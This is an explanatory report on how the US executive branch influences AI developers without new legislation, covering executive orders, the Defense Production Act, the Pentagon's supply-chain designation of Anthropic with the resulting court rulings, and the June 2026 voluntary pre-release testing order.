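# Executive Control of AI Models Without New Legislation: Voluntary Testing Orders and Access Restrictions

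## What a president can order without Congress

Governments can influence which AI models reach the public, and who may use them, without passing a new law. They can ask developers to cooperate, write conditions into contracts, or apply statutes that legislators passed with other products in mind. In the United States, President Donald Trump's administration did two of these things within ten days in June 2026, without a vote in Congress. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary government testing of the most capable models before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Anthropic then withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. How far an administration can go without new legislation depends on where a president's power comes from and on how companies build and sell AI models.

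### Four terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A leading model can be unremarkable a year later, so any rule about frontier models needs a threshold that somebody keeps up to date.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. The weights and the model's architecture, which specifies how to calculate with them, together make up a working copy of the model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Some companies publish their weights, but Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private.

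Customers with remote access send requests to a model over the internet and receive only its answers, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The provider can log what each customer does, block some requests and close an account immediately, so a government that wants to cut off a group of users can go to a single company.

A jailbreak is a way to get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Developers train models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help breaking into a network, and often run a second program that screens prompts and responses. A user may get past both by presenting the request as fiction or splitting the task into pieces that look innocent. No developer has found a safeguard that stops every attempt.

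### Whom an executive order binds

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term, though presidents have issued such orders since George Washington. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for Congress, the White House budget office usually circulates a draft among agencies, Justice Department lawyers check its legality, and the president signs it. A president who skips these steps faces no legal consequence.

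Agencies follow the president's orders because he runs the executive branch, but he can bind a private company only if he has legal authority over it. Richards names two possible sources of that authority: Article II of the Constitution, which makes the president chief executive and commander in chief, and statutes in which Congress delegates power to him. Orders that rest on the Constitution alone tend to concern foreign relations or the military, and presidents usually need a statute to give orders to domestic businesses. In April 2020, for instance, Trump invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to keep meat and poultry plants open.

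Without such a power, an order binds only the government. In September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter concluded in *What's In A Name* (2026) that the order changes no statute, puts no obligation on private parties and carries no penalty. Presidents can also reorganize their own staff, but creating an office gives it no new authority over companies. In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026). The Justice Department followed in November with a unit to combat foreign and criminal misuse of the technology, which Engadget covered in *DOJ just launched something called the Super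 Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

A president can also revoke a predecessor's order at once and for any reason. Richards gives the example of a requirement that federal contractors post a notice about union membership. George H. W. Bush imposed it in 1992, Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Trump revoked President Joe Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, as the law firm Lewis Brisbois notes in *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026). Congress can make an order last by writing it into statute. The Supreme Court has also treated a mention in a spending bill as approval after the fact, so a budget line for the 2026 testing scheme might count as congressional approval, even if the sum is small.

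### The steel seizure case

The leading case on a president acting without a statute is the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, a few hours before a national steel strike, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Government lawyers argued that a stoppage would be a catastrophe and that the president had inherent power to prevent it. They did not rely on any statute. Two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them and complained that the procedure in the Defense Production Act was too cumbersome for the crisis. Less than eight weeks after Truman's order, the Court ruled against him six to three.

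Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorised the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected an amendment that would have allowed such seizures in emergencies. The president's command of the armed forces did not allow him to take private property to keep production going. Black concluded that Truman had in effect made a law, which only Congress can do.

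Later courts have relied more on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who thought a president's power depends on what Congress has done. He sorted cases into three categories, and each has at least a plausible AI example.

In Jackson's first category, Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication. The president then has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate, so the action is hard to challenge. Biden claimed such authorisation in October 2023, when he used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic rests on a similar claim under export-control law. Such claims depend on how the statute is read, and if its words do not cover the action, the action falls outside this category.

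The second category covers actions on which Congress has been silent, which Jackson called a "zone of twilight." Executive Order 14409 belongs here, if it needs classifying at all. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump cites the Constitution and the laws in general but no particular statute. He commands only agencies and invites developers to take part, so his authority over his own officials is probably enough. Compulsory testing would have a much weaker legal basis if it relied on the same general authority. Jackson expected such cases to depend more on events than on legal theory, though long practice helps a president. In *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915), which Richards discusses, the Court accepted a presidential power to reserve public land after Congress had let at least 252 such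 orders stand. Compulsory testing of AI models has no comparable history.

The third category covers actions that go against the expressed or implied will of Congress, where the president has only his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress has over the subject. Trump's order of 11 December 2025 against state AI laws comes closest to fitting it. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws, five months after the Senate voted 99 to 1 against freezing them for ten years, as the Mexican newspaper Excélsior recounts in *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"* (2026). A critic could count that vote against Trump, as Black counted a rejected amendment against Truman.

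The fit is imperfect because a vote against a freeze does not forbid the executive to sue. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Justice Department has intervened in the developer xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Trump's order is more open to legal challenge where it tells agencies to consider withholding certain grants from states whose AI laws he opposes. In *San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), a federal appeals court put an earlier Trump order in this category because it attached conditions to federal grants without Congress's approval.

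An administration that feared an AI emergency could find some support in the Youngstown opinions for claiming more power. Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman, thought that a president must follow any emergency procedure Congress has laid down, but that where none exists, his power depends on the gravity of the situation. Three dissenters would have upheld the seizure. Because Congress has passed no procedure for a dangerous AI model, Clark's reasoning leaves a president more room than Black's. Still, these opinions are weak support for a company-wide command. Jackson observed that the framers knew about emergencies and provided almost no special powers for them, perhaps because they suspected that such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

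### What a developer risks by refusing

The weakest instrument is a request, which a developer can decline without breaking any law or owing a penalty. Executive Order 14409 makes such a request, and Trump specified in it that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance (a rule that bars release until the government approves). Lawyers nonetheless warn clients that refusing may disadvantage them later. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) suggests that taking part may become an industry norm.

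An agreement goes a step further because the developer has signed it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers, and a company can decline to sign. If a company signs and then backs out, the consequences depend on the terms, and many public pledges have no terms that a court could enforce. In September 2026 six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits. In December they agreed on deadlines, including one for hiring external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company that misses the deadline risks embarrassment. The pledge may also be cited against it in a later dispute because, as Arnold & Porter point out, such commitments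 can shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed.

A president can set conditions on what the federal government buys. A developer that refuses them loses the sale but can still serve other customers. Trump's July 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" sets conditions of this kind. A harsher measure is the supply-chain risk designation, a finding that a supplier endangers federal systems, which bars or limits its use in government contracts. Courts can block purchasing conditions. Richards cites a 1996 appeals court ruling that struck down a Clinton order against contracting with employers that permanently replaced lawful strikers.

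The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, can require a company to get a licence before it sends a controlled item abroad or releases it to certain foreign persons. A company that goes ahead without a required licence faces civil fines and, if it acted wilfully, criminal fines of up to $1 million per violation, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals. The company can avoid the requirement only by not exporting, which may mean losing much of its business if its model has customers around the world.

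A compulsory report costs developers far less to comply with, but it leaves them even less choice. Biden's 2023 reporting rule applied to developers even if they exported nothing and sold nothing to the government. Wilful refusal to supply information under the Defense Production Act can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Reporting does not delay a release. Officials learn what exists, but they need some other power to act on that information.

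### Why Claude Mythos Preview changed the administration's course

Until the spring of 2026, the Trump administration mostly treated AI rules as an obstacle to innovation. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to a limited group of organisations so they could repair their products first.

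A hands-off policy is hard to maintain with a model like this. A software flaw is harmless only until an attacker finds it, and a model that finds flaws quickly helps whichever side gets it first. Its release date and choice of early users therefore become security questions, even for officials who would rather leave the industry alone. The government also has its own networks to defend, and much of Executive Order 14409 deals with protecting federal systems, coordinating repairs with industry, and getting defensive tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Its test for frontier models measures only cyber capability. Trump could act on this danger without accepting AI regulation in general, which he criticises in the order's first paragraph.

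The evidence that Mythos Preview in particular changed the administration's position is good but indirect, since the order names no model. Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026) reports that the model partly inspired an earlier draft, which Trump backed away from. He did so amid concerns about American competitiveness, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Lewis Brisbois attributes the administration's change of position to new frontier models more broadly. The version Trump signed was still a departure, which Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes as the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release.

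### Main US actions, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House. |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with compulsory reports from developers of the largest models. |
| 29 August 2024 | The US AI Safety Institute announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. |
| January 2025 | BIS issues a rule requiring licences for exports of certain model weights. |
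| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110. |
| 13 May 2025 | The Commerce Department announces that it will rescind the January rule. |
| June 2025 | The Commerce Department renames the AI Safety Institute CAISI. |
| July 2025 | Trump signs "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws. |
| 27 February 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announces a supply-chain risk designation against Anthropic. |
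| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on voluntary testing before release. |
| 12 June 2026 | The Commerce Department sends Anthropic the letter that leads it to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14434 on the term "super intelligence". |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and the leaders of six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. |
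| 4 October 2026 | Trump names Jay Clayton to lead the Super Intelligence Force. |
| 5 November 2026 | The Justice Department announces its Super Intelligence Task Force. |
| 3 December 2026 | Officials and the Accord's signatories set dates for audits and internal controls. |

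## Defence statutes and government contracts as pressure on AI developers

Two administrations had put pressure on AI developers without new legislation before June 2026. Biden's 2023 reporting rule relied on the Defense Production Act, while the Pentagon under Trump used its position as a customer to demand new contract terms from Anthropic. When the company would not accept them in full, Hegseth moved to exclude it from defence work. Anthropic was still contesting that exclusion in court in late November 2026.

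### Two powers in the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 and has since extended it to natural hazards, terrorist attacks and other national emergencies, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. Much of the Act lets the president offer loans and purchase commitments to companies that make critical goods. Two other powers are more directly relevant to AI developers.

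Section 101 of the Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept a contract that he considers necessary for national defence, and to fill it ahead of its other work. An agency does this by putting a priority rating on an order. The supplier must then take the order unless an exception in the Commerce Department's regulations applies, for instance if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. If this delays other customers' orders, the Act protects the supplier from their claims.

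Section 705 lets the president collect information by demanding records, issuing subpoenas and surveying a whole industry to learn whether it can support national defence. BIS runs such surveys, typically of companies that make a part or material the armed forces depend on, and the recipients must answer. This power suited an administration that wanted to know about the largest AI models but had no statute for regulating them.

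### Compulsory reports on large training runs

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023) gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or had shown an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by automating cyberattacks. Such a model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to block these uses.

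Developers had to describe their current and planned training runs and how they protected those runs from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, how they secured the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous behaviour. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote guidance on such tests, the results had to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility of a model copying itself.

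A company can calculate how much computing it will use to train a model before it starts, but nobody can measure the model's dangerous abilities that early. Biden therefore set an interim computing threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic). The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

Anyone who acquired or held a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre with fast internal connections, also had to report its location and total computing power. At full speed, a cluster at the threshold would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs reach perhaps a third to a half of the theoretical speed, so the same job would take three to five weeks. Officials would therefore know of any single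 site with enough computing power to train a reportable model in about a month.

The legal basis was debatable. Section 705 covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence, and Biden tied the reports to the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI" for defence and critical infrastructure. On that view, a model that fails or is obtained by malicious actors is a supply problem. Critics answered that Congress had written the Act to secure production, and that testing whether a chatbot helps with biological weapons reveals little about industrial capacity. The order ended before any court ruled on the dispute.

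BIS ran a pilot survey in 2024 and that September proposed a rule to make the reports routine. Companies would have told BIS every quarter about any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer questions from BIS. The proposal kept Biden's main computing thresholds but raised the networking speed threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

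BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump took office. He revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and three days later told officials to review everything done under it and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his own AI policy. The reporting duty lapsed because it rested on a presidential instruction and an unfinished regulation. A final rule would have been harder to remove, since an agency normally has to propose a repeal and take comments. Section 705 did not change, so a later president could order new surveys without new legislation, provided the Act is in force.

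The Defense Production Act is very probably still in force. Congress has to renew most of the Act every few years, and the 2018 renewal ran only to 30 September 2025, so any use after that depends on a further extension. The administration treats the Act as in force. On 8 October 2026 it announced up to $150 million for domestic refineries under Title III, which covers financial support, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). The 2018 renewal gave the priority and survey powers the same expiry date as Title III. In November 2026 the Pentagon and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on barriers to 3D printing for defence, as Newsroom America reported. BIS has long used section 705 of the Act for surveys of that kind.

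### The contract terms that Anthropic refused

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, already had the Anthropic models it wanted when its dispute with the company began. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts the history largely from undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

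Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the public one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the models and had no technical means to enforce the policy.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law had not anticipated.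 He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth held that a contractor should not decide which lawful missions its product may serve. On 9 January 2026 he ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, so a concession to Anthropic would have required an exception to a general rule. By then both sides were also arguing in public. Amodei published a long essay and gave an interview to the New York Times, while newspapers published unnamed insiders' accounts of the talks.

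### The threat to compel, and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He warned that the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

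The Pentagon never carried out the second threat, so its legal strength is untested. Section 101 would have given some support to a priority order for the existing Claude Gov models without the two contractual limits. Anthropic could have replied that its usage policy was among its regular terms of sale, and that a buyer who rejects those terms cannot insist on priority. An order to retrain Claude to stop declining certain tasks would have stretched the Act further, because the Pentagon would have been demanding a product that Anthropic did not make.

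Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". On its face, that barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

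Michael then signed a four-page risk memorandum on 2 March, Hegseth made formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael also emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and told him they were "very close". The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the ban to contractors' work for the Pentagon.

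Hegseth relied on two statutes with different wording. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which dates from 2010, covers national security systems such as those for intelligence, command and weapons. It concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person" and lists sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction, followed by "or otherwise manipulate". Both statutes let officials exclude a supplier from certain purchases, but neither gives the defence secretary power over a contractor's unrelated private business.

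Challenges under section 4713 go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so on 9 March Anthropic filed two lawsuits, one there and one in California.

### The California ruling

Lin blocked all the measures on 26 March while the case continued, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Both times, she made clear that the Pentagon could buy AI from another supplier.

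On free speech, Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a protected subject, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech had substantially motivated that response. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech. The government's lawyers argued that a silent refusal of the contract terms would have raised the same risk. Lin found no evidence of this. Anthropic had kept the same two limits for two years while the Pentagon cleared and praised the company, and nobody at the Pentagon had raised a supply-chain risk until the argument became public. Hegseth's post attacked the company's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

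Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. A hearing might have mattered, because the memorandum rested on a mistake. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. According to unrebutted evidence, Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model or shut it down. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before use. Government lawyers did not defend Michael's claim in court. They argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future model, but conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI.

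On section 3252, Lin held that an "adversary" who may sabotage a system must act covertly, and that a supplier openly insisting on contract terms does not qualify. Before excluding a supplier, Hegseth also had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his six identical letters to congressional committees contained no such discussion. The government admitted that no statute supported the ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic.

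Lin sided with the government on a few points. She rejected the claim that Trump's directive violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken either no action or only interim steps against Anthropic.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April it declined to suspend the section 4713 designation. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026), but gave more weight to the danger of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

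On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude within the meaning of the statute when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. Anthropic had argued that words like "sabotage" and "malicious" limit the whole definition to bad motives. Katsas disagreed. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, he held that the statute concerns what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the reason.

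Katsas also found enough evidence of a real risk. Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing things government users asked for, and a dispute over its use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform. He thought officials could reasonably fear that a critical defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

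The facts in Lin's ruling make this evidence look weaker. The refusals she describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. An Anthropic executive had reportedly raised questions with another contractor about the use of Claude in the overseas operation, but nobody at the company tried to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection. Katsas has a stronger argument about future models. Anthropic decides what each new version learns to refuse, and no test can cover every situation a weapons system will meet, though the same is true of every AI developer.

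The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It considered prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards sufficient, and concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy. The two courts drew opposite conclusions from the same events, but they were reviewing somewhat different conduct. Lin was reviewing Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on private dealings, which retaliation explains far more naturally than it explains a decision about the Pentagon's own systems.

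Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 statute as protection against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and she did not think Congress meant it to apply to an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being named a national security threat.

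Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. In its petition, it accuses the majority of turning a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that potentially covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and full-court rehearings are rare.

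| Measure | What it barred | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Use of Anthropic's technology by any federal agency | Ruled unconstitutional in California |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Any commercial activity between Anthropic and the military's contractors, suppliers or partners | Ruled unlawful in California; the government conceded it had no statutory basis |
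| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Anthropic as contractor or subcontractor on national security systems | Set aside in California |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Anthropic's products in Pentagon systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon | In force; upheld by the D.C. Circuit, rehearing requested |

### Choice of supplier or punishment

The Pentagon's defenders argue that the military should make military decisions, a principle Anthropic accepts. A commander who relies on Claude needs to know beforehand whether it will work, and a limit on "lethal autonomous warfare" leaves room for argument about what counts. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had proposed, in a December 2025 meeting, that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception, an arrangement no army would want to depend on. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal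 Court's Ruling*, argues the Pentagon's side for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses.

This is a good argument for ending the contract. Anthropic had offered to help end it, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so. It does less to explain why the Pentagon also needed to label the company a security threat. Government lawyers said ordinary purchasing powers would not have dealt with Anthropic as a subcontractor inside other companies' products. This is a real problem because Claude runs inside many contractors' software. But Lin noted that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memorandum and that existing procurement rules already restrict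 risky subcontractors.

Hegseth's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act is awkward for the government. Lin saw a contradiction in treating Anthropic as essential to national security and, days later, as a danger to it. The two positions can be partly reconciled, because a buyer may badly need a product whose maker it finds unreliable. But an official who feared that Anthropic would sabotage its software would be unlikely to force the company to supply more of it, or to keep using Claude for another six months. Michael's friendly email of 4 March is just as hard to reconcile with that fear.

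On the evidence so far, the exclusion from Pentagon systems can plausibly be described as a harsh choice of supplier, while the wider bans look like punishment. The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" may matter more than how these measures are classified. Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so if that alone counts as manipulation, almost any of them could face the same designation. Their main remaining protection would be the secretary's own judgment of whether exclusion is necessary. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, objects to the ruling on similar grounds and to the uncertainty it creates for contractors.

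### How a buyer changes a developer's conduct

None of these measures stopped ordinary customers from using Claude. Contract pressure works through a company's income and doesn't require control over its releases, so it changes what the company will build or agree to without restricting public access. Before the dispute began, Anthropic had already made separate models for national security work, written a looser usage policy for them, and given up most of the remaining restrictions in the 2025 negotiations. The public version of Claude kept its own rules throughout.

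Pressure on one supplier also affects its competitors. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. A developer that saw this could drop a restriction from its next government contract, and the public would probably never know.

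The designation's effects also spread through contractors. A company that does defence work has to find every use of Claude in that work, including in software it buys from others, and some may find it simpler to drop Claude altogether. Before Lin's first ruling, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. These are the plaintiff's forecasts, and Lin's injunction prevented them from being tested. The section 4713 designation still has practical force, and the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit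 Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat it as an active requirement regardless of the California case.

Pressure through contracts has little effect on a developer that sells nothing to the government or its contractors, and it cannot keep a dangerous model off the market. Anthropic also showed that a company with enough other customers can resist it. By late November, it had accepted the loss of Pentagon business and years of possible litigation, and it had not given up its two restrictions. The government's need for good models weakens its threats further. In April, a few weeks after Hegseth had declared Anthropic a security risk, Amodei was discussing Claude Mythos Preview with senior White House officials, and the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had reportedly begun to use it.

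## The June 2026 order on voluntary testing before release

Executive Order 14409 covers models that nobody outside the developer has used yet, whereas the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned models the government already used. In section 3, Trump asks developers to let officials test their most capable models for hacking ability and to choose the first outside users together with the government. Much of this built on a practice almost two years old.

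### Testing agreements from 2024 to 2026

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the AI Safety Institute, later CAISI, access to major new models before and after public release. They also agreed to joint research on reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made their own agreements in May 2026, during the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*.

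Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with weakened safeguards, because testers can't tell whether a model is able to write attack code if its safeguards make it refuse. The 2026 agreements also allow tests in classified environments, where officials can presumably use material they would not show to a company.

CAISI has no power to delay a release. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the 2024 agreements did not provide for any public account of the testing and left out some frontier developers. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, says in Gold's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (2026) that CAISI lacks the staff and computing power that the companies have for rigorous testing.

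### The draft that Trump did not sign

In early May the White House was looking for experts to advise on a formal review process, though a spokesperson dismissed talk of an executive order as speculation. Later that month Trump backed out of signing such an order, saying he did not want the federal government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

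*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences between the abandoned May draft and the signed order, both in the part on frontier models. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14, and Trump settled on 30. He also added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the framework's drafters must consult. The draft had left out the Commerce Department, which already had testing agreements with five developers through CAISI.

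The abandoned draft was probably voluntary, like the final order, unless there was an even earlier version that has not surfaced. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, described the draft as a mandatory 90-day review and dated its withdrawal to 21 May. But BGR, a lobbying firm that compared the texts for its clients, does not list a change from mandatory to voluntary review. It would probably have noticed one, since that change would have been far more important than the change in the number of days.

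Government lawyers were still working on the order's legal basis after the cancelled signing. A seven-page draft dated 24 May includes a section in which the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a White House office, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel discuss legal authorities. The administration has refused to release the draft, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small AI news site that summarises a government letter and index.

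### Section 3, clause by clause

Trump gave three officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the scheme: the treasury secretary, the defence secretary acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the homeland security secretary acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

Section 3(a) requires these officials to develop a classified benchmark for a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. This could mean only choosing the threshold, but it makes more sense if the director also decides which models exceed it, since a secret threshold is of little use to anyone who cannot see the test.

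*New AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes a possible move away from computing thresholds like the one in Biden's order. Computing power is only an indirect measure of danger, since a model trained with little of it may still be very good at breaking into networks. A benchmark measures that ability directly. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to the test or tune it to score just below the threshold. Secrecy also prevents developers from checking their own models, and outsiders from checking whether officials treat competitors alike. Officials need to share their assessments only "as appropriate". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but is mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

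Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework that would let developers ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they could give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners", under terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property.

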